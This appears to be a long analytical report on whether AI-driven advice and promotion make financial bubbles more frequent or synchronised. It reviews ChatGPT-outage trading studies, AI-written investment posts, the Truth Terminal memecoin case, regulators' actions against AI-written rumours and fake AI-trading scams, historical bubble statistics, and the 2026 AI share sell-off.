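Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024 to look for signs that small investors herd because they use the same model. The outages lasted from 16 minutes to a whole trading day.

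The study compares trading over five-minute intervals. If ChatGPT is down at 1pm on a Monday, for example, it compares trading in each share between 1pm and 1:05pm that day with trading in the same share at the same time on the five previous trading days. This allows for differences between companies and for how trading usually varies over the day. Public records don't name the traders, but brokers usually send small investors' orders to dealers who beat the market price by a fraction of a cent, so the study identifies the orders by those fractional-cent prices. The final data cover 2,340 shares that small investors trade heavily.

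| Measure | Change while ChatGPT was down |
|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of trades they made | −6.3% |
| Share of price movements that one common pattern explains | 11.4%, against 17.0% normally |
| Volatility specific to each company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

A typical interval had 65 trades by small investors, and an outage reduced that by about four. The third row shows how much of the movement in share prices is explained by the single pattern that best describes how all the shares move together. That pattern explained less of the movement during outages, which means prices moved more independently.

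Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer". If so, investors would share the same mistakes, which would not cancel out, as in the noise-trader models. Small investors normally have a weak tendency to sell shares that rose overnight and buy ones that fell, but it was nearly six times as strong during ChatGPT outages. If AI advice does discourage this kind of trading, small investors would do less to slow a rising price.

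### A large effect from a small change in trading

The 27.5% figure is hard to believe. Volatility here is a standard deviation, so a 27.5% fall would mean that people's access to ChatGPT accounts for nearly half the variance in the American market's five-minute movements. The market average gives most weight to the largest companies, whose prices small investors find hardest to move. If small investors did a fifth of all trading, a 5.6% drop in their volume would remove only about 1% of total trading.

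How similar people's errors are can matter far more than how many people trade. But the study's direct measures of small investors' orders changed much less during ChatGPT outages than prices did. Their orders in a given share were no more one-sided when ChatGPT was working. Within industries, one common pattern explained 2.5% of the variation in their buying and selling when ChatGPT was working and 1.5% during outages. Across the whole market, the figures were 3.2% and 3.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

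A simpler explanation is that some outages happened on unusually calm days, or followed unusually volatile ones. Trading, volatility and the tendency of shares to move together are all lower on calm days. The study has more than 100,000 observations of market volatility, but the figure is the same for every share on a given day, so the evidence amounts to 21 outages and about 100 comparison periods. That is few enough that a couple of unusual weeks could affect the result.

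At least two outages seem to have been compared with unusual days. The comparison days for the outage of 20 March 2023 were in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The outage of 26 December 2024 ran from 2pm to 4pm, and its comparison days include 18 December, when the US central bank announced its interest-rate decision at 2pm and the S&P 500 closed almost 3% lower. Xiaoxue He repeated the analysis without four outages that coincided with scheduled economic news, but those four did not include either of these two.

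Another check used dates one day before each outage. Small investors made 2.4 fewer trades per interval than usual on these false dates and 4.1 fewer during the real outages. The drop before the real outages could be chance, or part of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT failed.

Another reason for doubt is that half of the total outage time came before the end of March 2023, when ChatGPT was less than four months old and its public version couldn't look up the day's news. So it probably couldn't have given investors a common signal about that afternoon's market, though it could still have taught many of them to read a chart or a balance sheet in the same way.

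The study also has no record of what users asked ChatGPT, what answers they got or which trading accounts were theirs. Outages cut off professional traders and journalists too, so amateurs may not be responsible for all of the change. Some investors probably switched to another chatbot during an outage and still had AI advice, which would make the measured effects too small.

Investors' use of AI has grown a lot since then. International Adviser reports that two thirds of the younger investors in the FCA's survey regularly use AI for help with investing, and that 38% of respondents would be happy to make a decision based on its output alone. Any effect AI has on trading could therefore be larger now than ChatGPT's was in early 2023.

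### Better informed or more alike?

Other studies are more favourable to AI tools. According to Xiaoxue He's summary, Cheng, Lin and Zhao also used ChatGPT outages and found that the tool helps small investors make better-informed trades. Ecker and colleagues examined questions people had sent to a large AI provider and likewise linked AI use to better-informed trading. Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov found that during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, while risk-adjusted performance did not change. If ChatGPT made investors behave more alike, the ban should have had roughly the opposite effect on correlation. The result also fits Baldinger's finding that an AI assistant moved people towards index funds.

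Both sides could be partly right. AI might make the average trade better informed while making the remaining mistakes more alike.

If a share's price recovers after small investors sell, they probably overreacted, because the price should stay down if they sold on good information. Normally, when they sold a share heavily, its price fell a little further over the next few minutes and tended to recover within three days. During ChatGPT outages the recovery disappeared, which Xiaoxue He takes as evidence that ChatGPT encourages overreaction. But most of the differences between outages and normal days are only just distinguishable from chance, and over five days the imaginary outages produced a bigger difference than the real ones.

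The evidence from trading costs is also inconclusive. The gap between buying and selling prices that investors actually paid was 4.4% narrower during outages, which the study interprets as evidence that ChatGPT harms the market. But dealers also widen that gap when they fear that customers know more than they do, and Ecker and colleagues linked AI use to both better-informed trading and higher trading costs.

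The overreaction appeared in selling, not buying, and this is the most important detail for bubbles. Xiaoxue He suggests that selling reflects more deliberate thought, because people can sell only what they already own but tend to buy whatever catches their attention. A shared tendency to oversell might end a bubble sooner, but it wouldn't inflate one. Hansen and Lee's laboratory work can't supply the missing evidence on buying, because it gave each AI trader a separate hint.

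Shares moving together for five minutes is also very different from a mania in which property, crypto and technology shares all boom over the same two years. And the outages test the effect of shared advice, not of promotion. When ChatGPT goes down, advertisements, group chats and influencers carry on, and a promoter who used ChatGPT has probably already written the day's posts. A drop in trading during an outage is therefore very weak evidence of how many people buy because someone promoted the asset to them.

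### AI-written posts on investment forums

Online posts about companies are closer to promotion. For *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected articles and posts about American companies from June 2022 to December 2024 on WallStreetBets and Seeking Alpha, a subscription site that pays authors for investment analysis. They used GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, to estimate the probability that AI had written each one.

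Before ChatGPT, the average probability was close to zero on both sites, so the software seems to raise few false alarms. On WallStreetBets it reached 7.1% by the end of 2024. On Seeking Alpha it peaked at 13.7% in late 2023 and fell after the site began to discourage AI-written articles. The software was 98% accurate in a test on investment posts, but the researchers had generated the AI text for that test themselves. A promoter who edits the text or uses a newer model might be harder to catch.

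These figures measure AI writing, not promotion. Someone who uses AI to write a post may own the share and want to sell it, or may just want help with grammar.

What followed the posts differed sharply between the two sites:

| After AI-written content | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' comments | Disagreed about 10% less | Took on the mood of the post |
| Trading conditions | Smaller gap between buying and selling prices | Heavier trading and larger price swings |
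| Returns | Bullish articles preceded a 0.35% gain over a week, with no later reversal | Odds of an extreme daily gain 44% higher over the next week |

Seeking Alpha has more than 60 editors who review articles before publication, and authors must disclose their holdings. WallStreetBets does not review posts in advance. Hirshleifer and colleagues think this helps explain the difference, along with the kind of people each site attracts. If they are right, the effect of easily produced writing on a market depends heavily on whether anybody checks it.

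But AI-written posts may not have caused the swings on WallStreetBets. The probability that a post was AI-written was 44% to 55% higher after periods of heavy buying by small investors, so these posts tended to appear once a crowd had already formed, and shares with excited crowds are volatile anyway. This timing does support the idea that promotion amplifies booms that something else has started.

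The size of the effect is also easy to misread because extreme daily gains are rare to begin with. In this study, an extreme daily gain is a share's best day in 21 trading days that also ranks among the top tenth of all shares. The odds of the simpler event, a best day in 21, rose by 18% over the following five days. If the chance on an ordinary day is one in 21, that increase makes it about one in 18.

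Some of the results changed between drafts. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, found that AI-written content didn't predict future returns on either site and made comments more uniform on both. The later version found that it did predict returns on Seeking Alpha, and that it made comments more uniform only there. Both versions found more active trading on WallStreetBets, so that result is more dependable.

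In the earlier draft, the odds of an extreme gain were 57% higher on the day of an AI-written post on WallStreetBets. Posts there appear instantly, so a morning price jump could easily have prompted a post that afternoon.

### An AI account and its token

The best-known token that an AI promoted is Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. In 2024 the researcher Andy Ayrey ran an AI account on X called Truth Terminal, which spent months posting about a joke religion based on a crude internet meme. In October an anonymous user created GOAT on Pump.fun, and Truth Terminal began to promote it. The token's market value passed $1 billion in November and later fell by more than 90%.

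This is the closest real case to the fake accounts that might spend a long time building a community before mentioning an asset. The AI had a following, a running joke and a recognisable personality before there was anything to buy. But Ayrey supervised it, and people knew that it was an AI, which was much of its appeal. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had also given it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer, which brought it publicity that most accounts never get.

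GOAT shows that an AI account can help start a mania with a paper value of a billion dollars, but not that many such accounts could do so at once. A talking AI with its own token was newsworthy in October 2024, but it would not be if there were already a hundred of them. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of novelty and an existing audience than for that of cheap text.

### Seventeen articles about soda ash

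Enforcement cases show more ordinary uses of AI by promoters. In August 2026 the Sichuan office of China's securities regulator punished a trader who had used AI to write false articles about soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes the ruling.

On 28 November 2023 the trader published four similar articles claiming that a boiler had failed at a large producer and that repairs would take at least six months. Two days later the trader published 13 more, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the factory. Anyone who believed either story would expect a shortage and a higher price. Over the same period the trader dealt in soda ash futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date.

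| | Boiler story | Earthquake story |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 4 | 13 |
| Total reads by the next day | 2,061 | 6,733 |
| Reads of the most popular article | 1,749 | 2,219 |
| Average reads of the others | 104 | 376 |

Three times as many articles drew about three times as many reads, so these results show no sign of the steeply diminishing returns that stock spammers faced. But an earthquake may be a better story than a broken boiler, and two batches are too few to tell whether the subject or the number of articles made the difference. AI made it easy to produce 17 articles, but they drew few readers.

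The trader made 85,000 yuan (roughly $12,000) after fees. The regulator confiscated the money and added a fine of 400,000 yuan. The profit isn't a reliable measure of how the articles affected the price, because the regulator counted all the trader's profit from futures during the period as illegal, without needing to show that the articles had produced it. An ordinary price movement could have earned the same amount.

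The trader argued that the articles had no real effect on the market. The regulator rejected this defence, saying the articles had disrupted the normal flow of information, but the report of the ruling contains no evidence of a price change. Investors did question the company about the stories on a stock exchange website, and other people reported the trader to a regulatory hotline. If one reader in 100 had bought futures, that would have been about 88 buyers in a national market for an industrial commodity.

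每日经济新闻's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万！整治资本市场AI“小作文”就要一剑封喉* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business newspaper, calls the profit trivial compared with the whole futures market. Its greater concern is that AI models might absorb such articles and repeat them to investors who ask about the market. An article would then reach more people than the few thousand who read it directly, and promotion would become the kind of shared advice that the outage study tried to measure.

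The people in two other Chinese cases earned even less. In August 2025 one person published a false story about large chip orders for a listed company, and another rewrote it with added exaggeration. They made about 120 and 174 yuan respectively, and the Beijing office fined them 200,000 and 250,000 yuan. The second person argued that AI had generated the text, but the regulator rejected this defence.

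Fines of this size should deter people who expect to be caught. In the soda ash case, the gain from spreading rumours was 85,000 yuan, and the net loss after punishment was 400,000 yuan. With those figures, spreading rumours loses money on average if the chance of punishment is above about 18%. The actual chance is unknown. The soda ash penalty also came nearly three years after the articles, which is a long delay for a deterrent.

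The published cases probably aren't typical of what promoters do, because someone who posts from a personal account while trading is easy to trace. A well-organised group that writes through hundreds of accounts and trades in other people's names would be harder to find and might make far more money. The cases do show that access to AI doesn't automatically make an amateur an effective manipulator.

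### What the British scam figures count

In November 2026 the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, published figures that suggest a much faster spread of AI promotion. A third of adults in its survey had seen an investment promotion they believed used AI. Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise* shows that reports of investment fraud mentioning suspected use of AI rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, an increase of 395%.

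These are reports to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, in which someone mentioned AI. They are not confirmed cases of AI fraud, and many victims never report anything. The total could have risen because criminals used AI more, because victims got better at spotting it, or because people now suspect it more readily. If 1,000 reports each year were about scams that really used AI, and the share of those victims who mentioned AI rose from 19% to 96%, the statistics would look the same. Awareness is unlikely to have risen that much in one year, so AI fraud has probably grown, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

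The survey figure has a similar problem because it records what people believed they saw. It includes human-made advertisements that looked artificial and leaves out AI-made ones that looked human. It also covers lawful promotions as well as scams. Among under-35s, 56% thought they had seen an AI-generated investment promotion. They may see more of these promotions or be quicker to suspect AI.

Confidence in spotting AI investment scams isn't much of a safeguard. About three quarters of under-35s said they could identify one, but fewer than four in ten would check that a firm had the regulator's authorisation before investing, compared with almost three quarters of over-65s.

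A third of British adults is about 18 million people, so there was one report mentioning AI for about every 19,000 people who believed they had seen an AI promotion. Most of them presumably ignored it. Victims of investment fraud of all kinds lost an average of £28,188 in 2025/26. If the AI cases were typical and each report came from one victim, the 956 reports would represent losses of about £27 million, which is serious for the victims but tiny compared with the value of even one medium-sized listed company.

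### When the money never reaches the market

Even a very successful scam may not affect any asset's price. In September 2026 the SEC sued two supposed trading platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Its complaints, which no court has yet ruled on, describe how such schemes work.

According to *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026), the operators of Cryptoaiml ran WhatsApp groups and posed as professionals from well-known firms, including the president of Citadel Securities. They offered trading signals from an AI with a "98% accuracy rate". Investors who opened accounts saw their balances grow on screen. When they tried to withdraw, the operators said the accounts were frozen and demanded further payments to unlock them. More than 300 people lost about $12.5 million.

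Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports losses of more than $2.5 million at TSAI Pro, which claimed to rent out AI trading bots. The groups promoting Cryptoaiml also contained supposed fellow investors who boasted of their gains. The staged first purchase of the cascade model here became a whole staged crowd. The crowd may well have persuaded people, but the SEC says that no trading took place on either platform.

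The operators kept the victims' money and never bought the assets shown on the screen. Victims who pay in crypto have to buy some first, which creates a little demand, but the thieves cancel it out when they sell the crypto for ordinary money. The Cryptoaiml operators urged people to raise cash by selling shares from their brokerage and retirement accounts. If these schemes affected the stock market at all, they pushed it down very slightly.

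These scams also compete with bubbles for the same money. Bloomberg Law's *Fake Crypto Platforms, WhatsApp Clubs Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2025) reports an earlier SEC suit accusing seven companies of using WhatsApp clubs, AI "signals" and fake crypto platforms to take at least $14 million. Together the three suits allege thefts of about $29 million, almost as much as buyers still had in all of Pump.fun's new tokens at the end of September 2025.

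In these cases, AI was mainly a selling point. The operators told a story about AI making money, which they could write without using AI. A victim who reported such a scheme in Britain may well have mentioned AI, and the report could have been counted in the same total as one about a celebrity deepfake. Counts of "AI scams" can therefore rise because AI is a fashionable investment, even if promotion has become no cheaper.

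Some schemes do involve real assets. Claims Journal reports that apparent WhatsApp schemes have also caused volatile trading in the smallest listed companies. According to InvestmentNews, shareholders have accused Ostin Technology of a $950 million pump-and-dump driven by deepfakes. In schemes like these, victims' money buys real shares and can raise their price. Official counts that group these cases with fake platforms can't show how much AI promotion reaches real markets. To measure that, investigators would have to record what each victim's money bought, as well as whether the victim mentioned AI.

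## How often bubbles occur and what makes them coincide

The field evidence on AI covers only about four years, and much of it concerns minutes or days of trading. To tell whether AI is making bubbles more frequent, researchers need to know how often bubbles happened before, which depends heavily on what counts as a bubble.

### Booms that went bad

In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) collected yearly returns for about 40 national stock markets, mostly from 1900 onwards, including markets that wars and revolutions had closed. He defined a boom as a market doubling in one calendar year or over three, and a crash as a market halving. Greenwood and colleagues studied industries. They counted a boom only if an industry had doubled in two years, beaten the market by 100 percentage points, and risen at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition rules out most recoveries from a slump.

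| What boomed | Booms | What counts as a crash | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National markets that doubled in one year | 72 | Half the value gone five years later | 15% |
| National markets that doubled over three years | 460, many overlapping | Half the value gone five years later | 10% |
| US industries, 1928–2012 | 40 | A 40% fall from any point in the next two years | 53% |
| Industries in 31 other countries, 1987–2012 | 107 | A 40% fall from any point in the next two years | 50% |

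Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a crash. Suppose prices double to 100, rise further to 160 and then fall to 80. Greenwood and colleagues would call that a crash, because prices have halved from their peak, but Goetzmann would not, because prices are only 20% below the 100 they reached when they doubled. Prices also swing more in single industries than in whole markets.

Both studies find that a crash is more likely after a boom. In Goetzmann's data, a market has about a 6% chance of halving over five years at any time, and a 10% chance after doubling in three years. *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (Advisor Perspectives, 2017) reports that an American industry has a 14% chance of crashing in a randomly chosen two-year period, and a 53% chance after a run-up. Yet markets that had doubled were more likely to double again than to halve. Five years after doubling in one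 year, just over a quarter of national markets had doubled again.

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) also examines the American market as a whole, which never doubled within twelve months. It doubled in 65 of roughly 2,700 overlapping three-year periods. Ten of those doublings were followed by a complete reversal within five years, and seven by another doubling. The periods overlap so much that the ten reversals may reflect only one or two events, and Goetzmann and colleagues warn against calculating odds from them.

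They call bubbles "extremely rare", whereas the economic historians Quinn and Turner (2020), in *Bubbles in history*, write that bubbles "have become ubiquitous". Both can be right. In Goetzmann's earlier data, about 11 of the 3,470 market-years, or one in 315, were years in which a market doubled and then went on to halve. At that rate, a single country might have one such bubble in three centuries, but a world with 40 stock markets would have one about every eight years. Bubbles can therefore become more frequent because there are more things to trade, even if no market becomes more prone to them.

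### A test for explosive prices

Counts like these identify a bubble only after it has burst. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, look instead for the way prices grow during one. They divide the S&P 500's price by its dividends to get a ratio $y_t$ for each month, and estimate

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \alpha + \beta\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a random change. (The full version can also allow for other recent changes in the ratio.) Leaving $\alpha$ aside, if $\beta$ is zero, the ratio wanders without any tendency to speed up. If $\beta$ is 0.02, a ratio of 50 tends to rise by 1 in the next month and a ratio of 100 by 2. Economists call such growth explosive. A bubble should produce it, because buyers who pay more than an asset is worth need the excess to keep growing.

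A single test over 140 years could easily miss a bubble, because the crashes would offset the booms. Phillips and colleagues therefore repeat the test for every stretch of at least 36 months and keep the highest score. Between 1871 and 2010, that score was 4.21. In simulated data without explosive growth, the highest score passed 3.31 only 1% of the time.

To date each episode, they look at all the stretches that end in a given month and check whether the highest score is unusually high. After 1900 they found seven episodes that lasted at least half a year:

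| Dates | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1907 to February 1908 | Banking panic |
| August 1917 to April 1918 | Wartime crash |
| November 1928 to September 1929 | Boom before the great crash |
| September 1954 to April 1956 | Post-war boom |
| March 1986 to September 1987 | Boom before Black Monday |
| July 1995 to August 2001 | Dot-com boom and crash |
| October 2008 to April 2009 | Financial crisis |

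Three of the seven episodes were panics or crashes, because a rapid collapse can also look explosive. When Phillips and colleagues required an episode to last more than a year, only the booms of the 1950s, 1980s and 1990s remained, so the rule left out 1929. A change in the return that investors require can also produce explosive growth without a bubble.

Acting on such a signal would be hard. In the dot-com bubble, it appeared in July 1995, nearly five years before prices peaked. The test is also least reliable for short bubbles. In simulations, it detected about 80% of bubbles that lasted a tenth of the sample period and at least 95% of those that lasted a fifth. If cheap AI marketing made stories spread and fade faster, as it can in the epidemic model, the test would miss more of the resulting bubbles.

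### How long a doubling would take to notice

Greenwood and colleagues' 21 American crashes fall into about eight periods, judging by when the run-ups first qualified: the late 1920s, 1936–37, 1961, 1968, 1972, 1979–80, 1999–2000 and 2007–08. That is roughly one a decade. Suppose AI doubled that rate and bubbles arrived at random. Before concluding that the rate had risen, an observer might want to see enough bubbles that the old rate would produce that many by chance less than 5% of the time.

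| Years of counting | Bubbles expected at the old rate | Expected at double the rate | Number needed to be convincing | Chance of seeing that many if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 30 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39% |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 90 | 9 | 18 | 15 | 79% |

Someone who started counting when ChatGPT came out in 2022 would have to wait until the 2070s for a better than even chance of noticing. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the old rate as exactly known. Quinn and Turner's history of bubbles uses a stricter definition and covers 12 between 1720 and 2015 (13 if China's two share booms count separately), or about one every 25 years. At that rate, every wait in the table would be two and a half times as long.

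A tenfold increase would be much easier to see. There would be four bubbles every four years on average instead of 0.4, and three would be enough to stand out. An increase in small manias would be easier still to see, because they are so common. More than 4,000 Pump.fun tokens graduated in a single month, so a doubling would be obvious within days, though researchers would still have to show that AI had caused it.

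### What a bubble needs

There have been few large bubbles, so historians have mostly asked what they have in common rather than how often they occur. In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner compare a bubble to a fire, which needs oxygen, fuel and heat before a spark can start it.

The oxygen is marketability, or how easily people can buy and sell the asset. Shares are more marketable than houses because people can buy a tiny fraction of a company, and bubbles sometimes follow inventions that let people buy part of something they previously had to buy whole. The fuel is money and credit. People can buy more with borrowed money, and low interest rates on safe savings push them towards riskier investments. In 1852 the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that John Bull, the typical Englishman, "can stand a great deal, but he cannot stand two per cent". The heat is speculation, which grows as early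 buyers' profits attract novices who buy only because prices are rising. The spark is a new technology or a government policy.

Cheap marketing fits best under speculation, since it can recruit novices. Quinn and Turner say that the speculation needed to start a bubble is only a small fraction of the amount at its peak, so promoters may have some influence at the start. They also note that media attention draws people into technology booms, often with the story that a new era has made old ways of valuing companies obsolete. An AI assistant with a "buy" button would also make assets slightly more marketable. Marketing can't create money, but lenders advertise too, and AI that became very good at selling loans would increase the borrowing that fuels bubbles.

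Promotion has occasionally helped start bubbles. Despain (2021), in *Book Review*, reports that Quinn and Turner attribute the bubbles of 1720 to propaganda, fraud and government policy. But the promoters had state backing, and the founder of the French scheme could print money to support the share price.

If a bubble needs all three conditions, better marketing can't make up for a shortage of credit. The years from 1931 to 1981 are suggestive here, because Quinn and Turner's list has no major bubble in them. Commercial television spread during those decades and gave advertisers a powerful new way to reach households, yet no major bubble followed. (American law also restricted advertising for new shares from 1933, so promoters could not make full use of it.)

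The main weakness of the theory is how Quinn and Turner chose their cases. According to CFA Institute, they picked those in which prices doubled and then halved in under three years, with a substantial effect on the economy. Finding the three conditions in every case does not show how often the same conditions occurred without a bubble. Despain adds that the spark is often debatable. The American housing bubble of the 2000s may have been caused by government policy, as Quinn and Turner argue, or by financial innovation.

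Their later study of 12,000 investors in Britain's bicycle-share mania of the 1890s, *Riding the bubble or taken for a ride* (Quinn and Turner, 2021), gives more direct evidence about who joins in. It found that the worst losses typically fell on gentlemen who lived near a stock exchange and had plenty of money, free time and chances to speculate, rather than on the least informed investors. Trading apps now give almost everyone the opportunity that once required living near an exchange, and that may matter more than any improvement in advertisements.

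### Why borrowed money does the damage

Suppose someone buys an asset for $100 and its price falls by 40%. If the buyer used savings, the buyer loses $40 and nobody else loses anything. If the buyer borrowed $80 from a bank, the asset is now worth $60, and a buyer who can't repay leaves the bank $20 short. A bank that keeps $10 of its own funds for every $100 it lends had only $8 behind that loan. The loss uses up that $8 and another $12 that was behind other loans, so the bank has to lend less to everybody else, or fails.

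Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged bubbles*, tested how much this matters using share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 countries since 1870. They count a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rise unusually far above their trend and then fall by more than 15% within three years. That is a small fall for shares, so their list includes much milder episodes than Goetzmann's. They also calculate the trend partly from later prices, which nobody had at the time.

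Researchers sort bubbles into four kinds, by whether the asset was shares or housing and whether credit was growing unusually fast. Share bubbles without a credit boom did not make recessions worse, according to Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles*. Housing bubbles with a credit boom were the most harmful. Macrosynergy's *The toxic combination of leverage and bubbles* quotes the finding that these housing bubbles held back the economy more than twice as much as share bubbles with a credit boom. Five years after the start of a recession that followed such a housing bubble, output per person could still be below its starting level.

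The American housing boom had plenty of promotion. Despain mentions television programmes that encouraged people to buy houses and resell them quickly. These programmes could make people want a second house, but most of them still needed a loan to buy it.

People buy most of the heavily promoted assets of recent years, such as penny stocks and memecoins, with their own money. A large increase in such manias could ruin many households without harming banks. Promotion would be more dangerous if it persuaded people to borrow to buy these assets, or if banks began accepting them as security for loans.

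### Why booms coincide

Bubbles in different countries rose and fell together long before cheap communication. In 1720, shares in the South Sea Company rose 7.5-fold in London and those of the Dutch West Indies Company sevenfold in Amsterdam. Goetzmann reports that the Dutch shares crashed within a few days of London insurance shares, a lag that matches how long the news took to travel.

The usual modern explanation is money and appetite for risk. Miranda-Agrippino and Rey (2021), in *The Global Financial Cycle*, treat each asset's price movement as the sum of a common part and a part of its own:

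$$x_{it} = \lambda_i f_t + \xi_{it}$$

Here $f_t$ is a factor that affects all assets, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly asset $i$ responds to it, and $\xi_{it}$ is everything else. Using shares, corporate bonds and commodities from around the world between 1980 and 2019, they find that one factor accounts for about a quarter of the variation. European shares respond to it most and commodities least. It moves closely with measures of investors' willingness to take risks, and the US Federal Reserve has an important influence on it.

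The other three quarters have other causes, and some economists think even a quarter overstates the common part. Potjagailo and Wolters (2019) describe studies that question how important the global cycle is and whether its role has grown, and another that finds separate cycles for different types of asset.

Low American interest rates can lift crypto and shares together, but crypto can also boom without them. Bitcoin soared after the Federal Reserve cut rates almost to zero in March 2020, and lost more than 60% in 2022 as the Fed raised them quickly and technology shares fell too. But Despain's figures show bitcoin rising from $555 in August 2016 to $19,783 in December 2017, while the Fed raised rates four times. The manias in GOAT and $TRUMP also happened while rates were above 4%.

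Shared marketing could make assets move together either more or less. For example, an asset's price might have a variance of 100 units, with 25 from swings common to all assets and 75 from its own. If rival promoters push different assets at unrelated times, they add only to the asset's own variance. Adding 25 units would raise the total to 125 and reduce the common share to 20%. If promoters instead all advertise more when markets are rising, they might make the common swings 20% larger. Variance is proportional to the square of a swing's size, so the common part would rise to 36 units out of 111, or 32%. Prices become more volatile in both cases, but they become more synchronised only in the second.

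The timing of advertising across assets therefore matters more than the amount. Investors' use of the same few AI models could have a similar effect if the models responded to the same news by recommending risky assets in general. Even a small effect of either kind could change how closely prices move together from month to month, but starting booms in several countries at once would take a much larger one.

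Even when countries share a boom, it often starts at different times in each. Greenwood and colleagues detected dot-com run-ups in ten foreign countries. Germany's boom qualified as a run-up 23 months before its peak, while Switzerland's qualified only at its peak.

### The AI share boom and the sell-off of 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies were financing AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

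Chip shares had lost a quarter of their value, which was not yet a crash by the standards historians use. Greenwood and colleagues require a 40% fall, so the shares would have to drop by another fifth from that level.

People who see a bubble point mainly to valuations. The Spectator Australia puts the price of the S&P 500 at 41 times its companies' average earnings over the past ten years. In Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025), the scholar Vinsel argues that AI shares are further out of line with expected profits than dot-com shares were. The investment firm GMO (2026) was also convinced in January that AI was a bubble, but did not yet see the usual signs of a peak, such as a collapse in the most speculative shares.

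The argument that AI is not in a bubble is based on real sales. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia's revenue grew by 73% in a year. Past booms are also weaker evidence for a bubble than sceptics might expect, because most markets that doubled did not then halve.

Strong earnings don't rule out a bubble, because they may be temporary. If a share costs $100 and the company earns $5 a share, it looks reasonably priced at 20 times earnings. But if those earnings depend on a burst of spending by other AI companies and later halve, the buyer has paid 40 times the lower earnings. Rogelberg reports one economist's warning that AI earnings may not last. The economist John Higgins had concluded by March that one AI share bubble had burst and another was growing, yet the Nasdaq set a record in October.

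EconoFact describes two ways that earlier technology booms ended. Sometimes the technology took longer than expected to become useful, or something better replaced it, as railways replaced canals. At other times the technology worked, but investors could not earn enough from it to justify what they had spent. AI could therefore be as useful as its supporters expect and still be a bad investment at 2026 prices.

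Public discussion is not a reliable guide to whether a boom is a bubble. Firstlinks describes research by Stolborg and Greenwood, who found that the media seldom call a boom a bubble while it is happening, though GameStop was an exception. AI is another, because commentators have argued about an AI bubble since at least 2025. In August 2026 a strategist quoted in a Fortune headline described a "rolling sequence of bubbles" in AI rather than a single one. If that is right, the parts of the boom are less synchronised than the term "AI bubble" suggests.

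How much damage a crash would do depends largely on whose money is at risk. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* contrasts America's electronics bubble of the 1960s, which barely affected the economy when it burst, with its railway bubble of the 1870s, which led to the longest slump in the country's history. The largest technology companies at first paid for most of their data centres out of profits, so their shareholders would bear the losses. They have since borrowed much more by selling bonds, and the Bank of England has warned about this borrowing. Bondholders can absorb losses without a run on any bank, unless they bought the bonds with borrowed money or are banks. Jordà and colleagues measured only bank lending, so their results don't show whether a boom financed by bonds would end more like the dot-com crash or more like 2008.

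## What financial-stability authorities monitor

Debt is also the authorities' main financial worry about the AI boom. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's sales rise, although no outside customer has bought anything. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

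The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and about 9,500 times the value that buyers still held in Pump.fun's new tokens at the end of September 2025.

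Part of the Bank's concern is synchronisation. AI borrowing connects lenders and investors who used to have little to do with one another, so trouble in one market is more likely to reach the next. If a fund loses money on AI bonds, for instance, it may sell government bonds to raise cash, so the prices of both can fall together without any promoter. The Bank thinks sales by indebted hedge funds helped push up French government borrowing costs in 2026, though little of this spread to other countries.

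### Prices and borrowing

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 jurisdictions. At its June meeting, members discussed high asset prices, government debt, trading with borrowed money and private credit (loans from funds instead of banks) (Financial Stability Board, 2026). They also discussed powerful new AI models as a cyber risk, but the published summary doesn't mention herding or promotion.

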